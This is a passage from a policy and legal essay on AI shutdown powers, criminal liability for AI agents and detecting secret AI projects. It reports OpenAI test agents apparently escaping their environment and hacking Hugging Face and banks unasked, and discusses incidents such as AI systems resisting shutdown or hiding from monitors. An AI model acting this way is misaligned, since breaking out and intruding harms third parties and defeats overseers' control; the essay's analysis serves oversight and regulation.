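Companies also judge for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low,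 but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

A similar disagreement arose in May, when METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting a critic in and letting it publish its disagreement. McCandlish has also promised a report on how far the company meets its own policy. But METR could only publish its view, and the disagreement did not automatically trigger any action.

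### Powers to switch a system off

Two proposals from 2026 would create a legal power to order the emergency shutdown of an AI system or data centre. In Britain, Alex Sobel, who later took up the bill to ban superintelligence, proposed one in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

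| | UK amendment NC12 | US AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of State | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Condition | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has helped to compromise important computer systems, and that this poses a catastrophic risk | A "covered incident": resisting shutdown, hiding from a monitor, loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage |
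| Possible orders | Shutdown of an AI system or a whole data centre | Action in proportion to the incident, from suspending one account to full shutdown |
| Who must hear of it | Parliament, within seven days | Congress, with no deadline; users, where practicable |
| Challenge | The High Court may vary or cancel enforcement measures and award compensation | A petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; an appeal court within 60 days |
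| Penalty | Failing to install shutdown equipment, or to hold drills, is an offence | Up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order |

The British amendment is mostly about preparation. Operators of data centres used for AI would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line open to the government and hold regular drills. These preparations are sensible because a shutdown order is useless if nobody at the data centre can carry it out quickly.

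The MPs' "kill switch" proposal protects operators less than it appears to. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would get as much notice as possible, but the text requires written notice only after the government has closed premises or switched systems off, and only when it did so because it suspected an offence. The express right to go to the High Court, which can award compensation, also applies only when the government acted on such a suspicion. An operator that obeyed an order would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, so it might be worse placed to recover its losses than one that had broken the rules.

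The American bill offers a wider range of responses. The Secretary could start by suspending one user's access. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down or return to an earlier version, which matters if hospitals or power companies depend on the system. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, which investigators would need to find any escaped copies.

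A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would fail automatically. These rules are right for a device that doubles daily, since 1,000 copies would become 32,000 in five days. However, the bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a mistaken order could last until the Secretary or a court lifted it.

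Neither proposal would clearly have covered the Hugging Face breach, the best-known incident of the year. The British power applies to AI systems that a data centre makes available to many people in the UK or to essential services, but OpenAI's agents were in an internal test. The American bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could have claimed this exclusion, although the government could have replied that the test ended when the agents broke into another company. The bill is dated 13 July, the last day of the attack, so its drafters could not have had the case in mind. Both proposals could cover such cases by applying to anything a device does outside its test environment, whatever the test's purpose.

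The British government also cannot use its power on suspicion alone, because an AI system must already have helped to compromise a network. Computer Weekly reports that Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said the power would help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil, but such a belief would not meet the condition. The American bill likewise requires that an incident has occurred. Both powers would come too late to prevent the first escape, though perhaps in time to limit it.

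The American list of incidents is broad enough to include any "concealment of a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring mechanism, however trivial. If a coding agent hid a failed step from a log, the Secretary could in theory gain power over a company's main product. The proportionality requirement should prevent the worst abuses, but the company would have to obey an order before it could contest it.

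Rep. Ted Lieu's office published a supporter's statement that no law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut them down. This is perhaps the best argument for the bill. Even if no Secretary ever used the emergency power, the largest developers would have to build and maintain a way to stop their own systems. The bill applies only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue from the technology, so it would not cover a small laboratory or a person with a rented server.

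### What became of the British proposal

Eleven MPs supported Sobel's amendment, but the government did not endorse it. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the Commons debated it on 16 June alongside many other amendments, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tried again there, proposing what he called a "vital safety net" for use only as a last resort.

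The government rejected the idea in September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or someone abroad developed a similar one. This is a good objection to relying on a British shutdown power alone, but it is less persuasive when the agent is running in a British data centre and attacking British hospitals, since switching off that data centre would remove at least one source of the attack.

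The ThoughtSpot executive objects that large organisations run thousands of models and agents on shared systems, so shutting everything down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. He also argues that no shutdown power would have prevented the incidents of 2026, which resulted from badly configured test environments and poor monitoring. He is right about prevention, but a shutdown power is meant to limit the harm once an incident has started. His point about damage is a good reason to prefer the American bill's smaller measures, such as suspending one account, to an order that closes a whole data centre.

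The government chose to gather information instead. On 12 October it announced that it would look at how to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled its own amendment a week later, to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Later regulations would supply the details.

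Critics disagree about whether this new clause is too strong or too weak. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Miller thinks it does too little, because it applies when an incident results from "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, and a company that never monitored its agents had no oversight to lose. He reports that when an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Both criticisms could be correct, because a vague clause can give officials too much power over companies they dislike and too little guidance about the cases that matter.

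### Automatic triggers and official judgement

A trigger can either require officials to act or only allow them to. An automatic trigger is fast and hard to lobby against, and companies can plan for it. At the Davis-Besse reactor, officials had the power to order an early shutdown but delayed it, largely to spare the owner expense. If a rule had required the plant to close once staff had good reason to suspect cracks, the owner could not have persuaded officials to wait.

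Speed matters even more for a device that copies itself. In the earlier example, the builder notices an escape on day 10 and the clean-up crew needs three days to start. With an automatic order, the crew starts on day 13, when there are 8,192 copies. If officials first deliberate for a week, it starts on day 20, when there are about a million copies and the crew can no longer catch up.

But an automatic trigger acts on false alarms as well as real ones. In the earlier example, it would halt 4,995 safe projects to stop 90 dangerous ones. If a month's pause costs $100 million per project, pausing the safe ones would cost about $500 billion. Builders can also stay just below a fixed limit, for example by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones. Officials who use their judgement can also respond to warnings that the statute's drafters did not foresee, such as a message board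 that should not exist.

The less disruptive steps should probably be automatic, with the more disruptive ones left to officials. A builder who crossed a compute threshold would have to answer questions. A failed test would trigger an inspection. If a device escaped, or was found to have hidden from its monitors, the builder would have to disconnect it and preserve its records immediately, without waiting for a government decision. These steps interrupt one project for a few days, so a false alarm does relatively little harm.

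An official would have to decide on anything longer or wider, such as pausing a company's whole research programme or closing a data centre. The official would give written reasons, and the order would lapse after, say, ten days unless a judge renewed it. This limit would force the state to collect evidence quickly and protect the company from an official who would rather leave an order in place than take the blame for lifting it. If the device has escaped, ten days should be enough to show the judge that the copies exist.

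## Which acts should be crimes, and for whom

An emergency order stops a project but punishes nobody, so a builder who risks only an interruption may take the chance. Prison is a stronger threat, but mistakes do more harm in criminal law, because an innocent engineer in prison loses far more than a company whose project stops for ten days.

Legislators could consider at least seven offences. The table lists them roughly from least to most disputed, with a suggested mental element for each.

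| Act | Mental element | Likely defendant | Nearest existing offence, with maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately releasing a device | Knowledge that it will spread beyond its owner's control | Lone builder, engineer | US: damaging computers with a program (10 years, or life if someone dies); biological weapons (life) |
| Lying to inspectors or hiding an incident | Knowledge of the truth | Executive, company | US: false statements to federal officials (usually 5 years) |
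| Working without a required licence | Knowledge of what the device can do | Company, lone builder | US: possessing a select agent without registration (5 years) |
| Creating a device without containment | Recklessness | Engineer, or the manager who approved the work | Pennsylvania: risking a catastrophe (7 years) |
| Possessing precursors | Intention to build the device unlawfully | Lone builder, supplier | US: possessing a biological agent with no peaceful justification (10 years) |
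| Publishing designs | Intention that someone use them for a crime | Researcher, company | US: teaching bomb-making to further a violent crime (20 years) |
| Funding the work or conspiring to build | Knowledge of the unlawful purpose | Investor, executive | US: conspiracy (usually 5 years) |

### Release, concealment and unlicensed work

People seldom have a good reason to release a device that nobody can recall, so deliberate release could be a crime whatever the builder's motive. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a computer worm that deleted another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw that Blaster exploited. The author may have meant well, but Welchia's traffic overloaded networks.

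Existing offences cover most cases, which is the best argument against creating a new one. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, already punishes people who send out a program to damage computers. Anyone who develops or possesses a microbe for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. These laws might not cover someone who releases a device on purpose but hopes it will do good. A short statute with an exception for licensed field trials could fill that gap.

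Lying about an incident is also easy to condemn, because other people may need the truth to stop the device. Prosecutors have already used general laws against this kind of deception. In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers. Joe Sullivan, the company's security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign nondisclosure agreements while federal regulators were investigating an earlier breach. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation.

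A duty to report an accident may force people to supply evidence against themselves. In the United States an individual can refuse, but a company cannot. American aviation has a partial solution. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A law on self-replicating devices could similarly bar prosecutors from using a prompt, honest report against the person who filed it, while making it a crime to hide the incident.

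The offence of working without a licence is simple to prove and lets the state act before anyone is hurt, but it can also criminalise honest people. Someone who downloads an open-weight AI model may not know that it can break into servers. Prosecutors should therefore have to prove that the builder knew what the device could do, but not that the builder knew about the licensing act.

### Creating a danger before anyone is hurt

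Reckless creation is a harder case because the device may never escape. Suppose an unsealed test has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a release. A law that waits for harm would punish, on average, one of every thousand engineers who run such a test, and only after the device was loose, even though the other 999 took the same risk. The law can justifiably punish the test itself, whether or not the device escapes, for the same reason it punishes drunk drivers who get home safely.

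Opponents reply that prison is too harsh for people who have hurt nobody, and that juries will struggle to judge a risk that experts dispute. Some existing laws already allow prison for creating a risk, even if nobody is hurt. Pennsylvania makes it a felony to recklessly create a risk of catastrophe by using fire, explosives or any other means that could cause widespread injury or damage. A prosecutor could plausibly apply this to an unsealed microbe. The US Clean Air Act grades its offences by fault. Someone who releases a hazardous pollutant and puts others in imminent danger of death or serious injury faces up to a year in prison if they acted negligently and up to 15 years if they acted knowingly.

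The objection about juries has more force against some wordings than others. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law as too vague because it required judges to imagine an ordinary version of a crime and then guess whether that version carried a serious risk of injury. The Court did not doubt laws that depend on whether a defendant's actual conduct was risky. A crime of letting a device copy itself outside a sealed laboratory, knowing that it can find its own supplies, would probably survive this test, but a crime of possessing something that "could lead to" superintelligence, as the American ban bill reportedly puts it, would be much more vulnerable.

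The Morris worm shows how much criminal liability can depend on the mental element, meaning what the accused intended or knew. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to show how weak the internet's security was. The program checked whether each computer already had a copy. Because owners might fake the result, Morris made the program copy itself one time in seven even when the check found a copy. That rate was far too high, and computers at universities and military sites crashed or stopped responding. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

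Prosecutors charged Morris under the CFAA, which then punished anyone who intentionally gained unauthorised access to certain computers and caused at least $1,000 of loss. Morris argued that they also had to prove he intended the loss. In *United States v. Morris* (1991) the appeal court ruled that intending the access was enough and upheld his conviction. He faced up to five years in prison but received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

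Congress has since set different penalties for different degrees of fault. A first offender now faces up to ten years in prison for intentional damage. If a first offender breaks in on purpose, the maximum is five years for recklessly causing serious damage, and usually one year for causing damage without any proven fault. What prosecutors proved against Morris would now support only the one-year offence. They could probably prove recklessness too, because Morris had built in a check to limit copying and then weakened it.

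Britain's Computer Misuse Act goes further towards an endangerment offence. Since 2015 it has punished unauthorised acts on a computer that create a significant risk of serious damage, for example to the economy or the environment. The defendant must know that the act is unauthorised and either intend the damage or be reckless about it. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act threatens lives or national security. But a person who builds a dangerous worm and keeps it on his own computer has done nothing unauthorised, so a new offence of reckless creation would cover conduct that the Act does not.

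### Possessing precursors

The best argument for criminalising precursors is that police can act before anyone assembles the device. But most of the parts, unlike smallpox virus, have ordinary uses. Many people own powerful processors, and bakers buy yeast.

US law on the smallpox virus shows how strict such a rule can be. Making or possessing the virus without government authority carries at least 25 years in prison, whatever the purpose. The statute also covers any derivative of the virus that shares more than 85% of its gene sequence. In 2006 a federal biosecurity advisory board recommended repealing the statute because sequence similarity alone could not define a virus meaningfully. Two years later the Justice Department's lawyers had to explain that it did not cover naturally occurring relatives of the virus. A list of abilities that might lead to superintelligence will cause more confusion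 than a percentage applied to a virus whose whole sequence scientists know.

A broad possession law can also catch people who mean no harm. In 2004 Steven Kurtz, an artist who used harmless bacteria in his exhibitions, called an ambulance for his dying wife, and the police noticed his laboratory equipment. After a bioterrorism investigation, prosecutors charged him with mail and wire fraud over $256 worth of bacteria, and a judge dismissed the charges in 2008. The federal offence of possessing a biological agent with no peaceful justification excuses research, and a law on precursors should at least do the same. It would be better still for the law to require proof that the defendant intended to build the device unlawfully, and to rely on suppliers' records for everyone else.

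### Publishing designs

Once a design is public, anyone can build the device, and no court can make the design secret again. But defenders also need to read about dangers, and free speech is a stronger objection to criminalizing publication than to criminalizing any other act on the list.

A 1979 American case left the law unsettled. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print Howard Morland's explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had based on interviews and public sources. The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act made such information secret from the moment anyone worked it out. A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily banned the article because he thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. Six months later, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the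 case. The magazine published the article that November. No appeal court ruled on whether the ban was lawful.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The US government classed encryption as a weapon under its export rules and told him he needed a licence. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of appeal judges ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the licensing rules broke the constitutional protection of speech. The judges relied heavily on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. They also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences. The court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

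A paper explaining how a replicator works is clearly speech. Model weights are billions of numbers that people run but rarely read, so a court might treat publishing them more like handing over a machine. A legislature could therefore require licences to release dangerous weights while leaving papers alone. Teaching bomb-making is already a crime if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student plans to use it for one. This requirement protects honest researchers, but the crime would not cover a company that published dangerous weights carelessly.

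### Funding and conspiracy

Training a leading AI model costs so much that investors could stop many projects by refusing to fund them. The American ban bill would make it illegal to fund a banned system, but millions of people own shares in AI companies through their pensions. A crime of funding should therefore cover only people who know that their money will pay for an unlawful device.

Conspiracy law already allows people to be punished before they cause harm. Prosecutors must prove an agreement to commit a crime and, for the general federal offence, that one of the conspirators did something to carry it out. Two people who agree to build a biological weapon can face life imprisonment before either has bought any equipment. Conspiracy charges help police reach the organisers, but they can also catch a junior engineer who merely attended meetings where the crime was planned.

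### Does 20 years resemble a nuclear penalty?

The sponsors of the American ban bill compare its 20-year maximum with nuclear penalties. US law contains several nuclear penalties that they might mean, and the table lists these alongside the penalties for biological weapons.

| Offence under US law | Mental element | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in making an atomic weapon | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
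| Making or possessing smallpox virus without authority | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| Developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon | Knowledge | Any term up to life |
| Supporting a nuclear weapons programme run by terrorists or a state sponsor of terrorism | Wilfulness or knowledge | Up to 20 years |
| Running a reactor, or holding plutonium, without a licence | Wilfulness | Up to 10 years, or life if the aim is to injure the United States |

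The comparison is loose. The bill's maximum penalty matches the penalty for supporting a terrorist weapons programme, but it is twice the usual maximum for running an unlicensed reactor. The reactor offence may be the closer comparison, because reactors and AI models are both useful machines that can also be dangerous.

The larger difference is in the mental element. Every offence in the table requires knowledge or wilfulness, but the bill would punish recklessness. An engineer who took an unjustified risk with an AI model could face a longer sentence than one who knowingly ran a reactor without permission. A legislature could justify this if it thought a failed AI model more dangerous than a failed reactor, but it could not cite nuclear law in support.

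### Two scientists who went to prison

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents went to Lubbock. Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, then withdrew it. Nobody ever established what had happened to the vials.

Prosecutors brought 69 charges against Butler. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials and of smuggling plague into the United States, but convicted him on 47 counts. Forty-four of these concerned money, mainly payments from drug companies that he had kept from the university. The other three concerned plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without an export licence, in a parcel he had labelled "laboratory materials". The judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

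Butler's own report started the investigation that led to his conviction for other offences. The heads of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine told the Attorney General that the case could discourage researchers from working on defences against bioterrorism. A scientist who lost a vial today could reasonably conclude that it was safer to keep quiet. Protection for honest reports should cover the accident itself, but not other offences that investigators find, such as shipping plague in a badly labelled parcel.

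No Chinese criminal statute clearly covered what the biophysicist He Jiankui had done. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. It found that none of them was a qualified doctor, and that they had forged ethics documents and deceived the doctors who implanted the embryos. He pleaded guilty and received three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. His colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended.

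The court could punish He under existing law only because he had no medical licence. A qualified doctor who did the same experiment might have escaped that charge. China later made implanting gene-edited embryos a separate crime, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. He's case is good evidence that a specific offence can be better than stretching an old one. Releasing self-replicating devices should likewise be a crime in itself, so that prosecutors don't have to rely on a mislabelled parcel or a missing professional certificate.

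Safety researchers have a related worry because their tests can look like crimes. A carelessly drafted ban could forbid the Palisade experiments, even though the agents broke only into the researchers' own servers. Under US Justice Department policy, prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but a later administration could change that. A statutory defence would more reliably protect researchers who register their tests and keep them contained.

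### When an AI agent breaks in unasked

A person who tells an AI agent to rob a bank is guilty, just as if he had used any other tool. But nobody seems to have told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, sets out three ways to assign blame for an AI system's acts, which the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed:

- Treat the machine as an innocent agent, like a dog whose owner orders it to bite someone. The person behind it is guilty, but only if that person gave the order.
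- Hold the programmer or user responsible if the crime was a natural and probable consequence of what they did. In US law this doctrine normally applies to accomplices who already knew that some criminal scheme was under way.
- Convict the machine itself, which is easiest for offences that require no mental element.

The innocent-agent rule does not fit the Hugging Face breach because nobody ordered it, and the natural-consequence rule fits poorly unless someone at OpenAI was already part of a crime. Convicting the machine would achieve little. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that if a court banned one running instance of an agent, its user could start another, while banning the whole model would affect every other user. The problem is worse when a device can copy itself.

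Prosecutors would therefore look for a person or a company to charge. In Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), the law professor Paul Ohm suggests replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the breach, which he says would then read like an indictment with a confession attached. The substitution matters because under US federal law a company is generally guilty if an employee commits a crime on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. But the rule applies to people who act for the company, and courts have not extended it to software.

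Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no human at OpenAI appears to have asked for the access. By contrast, Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a company that deliberately switches off its safeguards and leaves a connection to the outside world could be guilty of recklessly causing damage.

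The Morris case makes that theory difficult. Under the statute, recklessness about the damage is enough, but the access must be intentional. Leaving a weak point in a test environment is poor evidence that anyone meant to enter Hugging Face's computers. The UK act has a similar gap. It treats causing an act as doing it, but the defendant must still know that the act is unauthorised.

The gap may shrink as incidents accumulate. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, thinks only the first company to have such an incident can plausibly plead ignorance. That goes too far, because a company can know that agents sometimes break out without knowing that a particular one will. But warnings about the same agents would be much stronger evidence of what the company knew. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a researcher found that by 13 May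 the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the company's servers. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

A prosecution would depend on who at OpenAI saw those signals, and when. Senator Josh Hawley claims that the company knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that METR's independent assessment did not determine when OpenAI found out. Prosecutors would have a much better case against an engineer who watched the agents enter another company's servers and deliberately left them running than against an executive who never saw the logs.

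If an agent's break-in killed someone, prosecutors would have less to prove. English law punishes killing by gross negligence with up to life in prison, and courts can impose an unlimited fine on a company if gross failings by its senior managers cause a death. The outcome of a case could therefore depend more on whether a hospital patient died than on what the engineers intended.

Defendants who did intend a break-in may also falsely claim that their agent acted on its own. Kingston describes people accused of computer crimes who successfully blamed malicious software on their machines. Developers should therefore keep records of agents' instructions long enough for investigators to check them.

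### The investigations, and a bill to close the gap

Nobody had faced criminal charges over the breaches by 13 October, according to Mills's *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (2026). Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that Arizona opened a criminal investigation in November into OpenAI and other AI companies over AI agents' apparent infiltration of banks. Kris Mayes, the state's attorney general, has not named the banks or the other companies. Her office is gathering evidence before deciding whether to bring charges, according to a Vietnamese report, Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026).

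Other states have mostly chosen civil law, which does not require proof of a crime. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the legal claims are public nuisance and unfair competition, so nobody can go to prison over them. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that every major AI laboratory has the same problem.

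Alabama is investigating OpenAI under its consumer-protection laws (Business Standard, *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face*, 2026). Florida asked a court to stop the company working on frontier models without outside oversight (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). A civil court can order a company to change its conduct without deciding what any engineer knew or intended, so these cases are easier to win than a prosecution.

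Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the criminal law. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes their AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would apply parts of the CFAA to an operator who knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage. A developer would be criminally liable for failing to install reasonable safeguards if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack. Murphy says the heads of AI companies could face prison.

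"Had reason to know" is a negligence standard, so the bill would criminalize conduct that now leads mostly to lawsuits. After the summer of 2026, every leading developer has reason to know that its agents can hack, so the parties in court would mainly dispute which safeguards were reasonable. The rule for operators is less clear. The bill should state that the operator must have been reckless, because software cannot be reckless in the legal sense.

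RedState's opinion piece *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects that the bill is like blaming a car maker because robbers used its car to escape, and warns that heavy liability would help China catch up. The comparison fits cases where a criminal misuses an agent that has sensible safeguards, but not the Hugging Face breach, in which the agent carried out the attack on its own.

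### Strict liability for developers

Krook would go further than the senators. He considers five situations in which an AI agent organises a crime, sometimes by hiring people who do not know what they are helping with. In one, a user tells an agent to make money, and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. Krook asks whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired helper would each be guilty in each situation, which gives 20 outcomes. He finds clear guilt in only one, no guilt in nine, and guilt that depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in the other ten.

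The nine are less alarming than they sound, because five of them concern the agent itself, which Krook does not want to prosecute. But he is right that an agent could do great harm without anyone having a guilty mind.

He therefore argues for strict-liability offences for developers whose agents cause systemic risks. His model is chemical manufacturing, where a company can be guilty when its chemicals get into a river even if it meant no harm. He thinks such offences would make developers more vigilant. He acknowledges, however, that developers have tried for years, without success, to stop people getting round their safeguards.

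The pollution cases support him on one point. In *Empress Car Company v National Rivers Authority* (1998), somebody opened the unlocked tap on a company's diesel tank and the fuel ran into a river. Britain's highest court upheld the company's conviction, although nobody had identified who opened the tap. It reasoned that vandalism is an ordinary risk a company should guard against, and that only something extraordinary would excuse the company. By the same reasoning, a developer could not escape conviction just because its agent had chosen to break out, since breakouts are now a familiar way for tests to go wrong.

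US food law applies strict liability to executives. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse. The prosecution had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent the problem, not that he meant to break the law. He was fined $250. Under the same rule, a judge sentenced two egg-company executives to three months in prison each after a salmonella outbreak that made thousands of people ill. An appeal court upheld the sentences in 2016.

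For self-replicating devices, however, strict liability would sometimes convict careful builders. In the earlier example of 100 careful builders, at least one would have a release in 63% of years, and it would be guilty however careful it had been. A fine would also have the same limit as a lawsuit. Prison could deter a company's executives, but a long sentence seems unjust for someone who took every reasonable precaution. Companies would also have a strong reason to conceal a release if it automatically made them guilty.

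A better rule would borrow from Britain's law on bribery. Since 2011 a company has been guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business for it, unless the company can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A company whose device escaped could be guilty unless it proved that its containment was adequate. It makes sense for the company to produce the evidence, because it knows what it did. Individuals would go to prison only if prosecutors proved at least recklessness. This would cover most of the gap that concerns Krook while leaving careful builders with a defence.

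### Whether prison deters

Longer sentences would deter less crime than most of these bills imply. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much better evidence that a higher chance of getting caught deters people than that a longer sentence does, especially when sentences are already long.

Harsher penalties do deter some crime. Helland and Tabarrok, in *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007), studied a California law under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years to life. The law reduced felony arrests by 17 to 20% among people who already had two serious convictions, which is a modest effect for such a severe penalty.

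Imprisoning 1% of offenders for 20 years and imprisoning 10% for two years both average 0.2 years per offence. Nagin's evidence suggests that the second policy would usually deter more crime, and it would do less harm to each person wrongly convicted. For a legislature with a limited budget, this favours hiring inspectors over raising the maximum sentence.

Inspections can also prevent harm directly. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared California workplaces chosen at random for inspection with similar ones that were not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces. This evidence is probably more relevant to AI companies than research on burglars, although workplace injuries are much more common than escaped replicators.

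Most deterrence research concerns ordinary street crime, and engineers and executives may respond differently. They have careers to lose, so even a short prison sentence might deter them. But a penalty deters only people who expect to do something punishable. Morris did not mean to crash the machines that his worm reached, and He Jiankui announced his experiment publicly. A penalty for releasing a dangerous device will not deter an engineer who believes that hers is safe. A penalty for skipping a required containment test is more likely to work, because she knows whether she has done the test. Even that depends on the chance of getting caught, which may be close to zero before a release if she works alone and no official has heard of her.

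## Whether controls can reach hidden and foreign builders

Builders can escape licensing rules, emergency orders and prison sentences by hiding, or by working abroad where officials have no authority over them. Officials could search harder for hidden builders, but a state that could find all of them would also know a great deal about everyone else.

Controls that miss some builders can still be worth having. In the earlier example, 100 builders with a 1% risk each had a 63% chance of at least one release in a year. If 60 of them work in a country whose rules halve their risk, the chance falls to about 50%. If 20 of those 60 then move abroad to avoid the rules, it rises to 55%. If every country adopts the rules, the chance is 39%. One large country acting alone therefore achieves about half the reduction in risk that worldwide rules would, or about a third if those 20 builders leave.

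### What gives a project away

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large buildings, unusual equipment and hundreds of specialists. Engineering a microbe may take only a small laboratory. In the 2010s a team at the University of Alberta built horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA that cost about $100,000. The team was studying vaccines and published its work, but a secret project would have looked much the same to its neighbours.

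The table gives rough ratings of how strongly each clue points to a secret project.

| Clue | Nuclear weapons | Engineered microbes | Molecular assemblers (hypothetical) | Frontier AI in 2026 | Frontier AI if training became cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Strong | Weak, except for listed strains | Unknown for the first; weak once one exists | Strong | Weak |
| Large sites | Strong | Weak | Probably weak | Strong | Weak |
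| Specialist staff | Strong | Moderate | Strong for the first; weak afterwards | Strong | Moderate |
| Energy use | Moderate | Weak | Probably weak | Strong | Weak |
| Whistleblowers | Moderate | Weak for a small team | Moderate for the first; weak afterwards | Moderate | Weak |

Frontier AI is currently closer to nuclear weapons than to microbes, because its builders depend on a few suppliers and a small pool of specialists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe this dependence in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print them. The paper estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical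 staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential.

A secret developer also has to hide the computers. The next table gives their number in H100s, a common AI chip that draws 700 watts. The training speeds and the judgements about hiding the computers come from Scher and colleagues. The last column assumes that the computing needed for a given model falls by two-thirds each year, which is their estimate of the historical rate.

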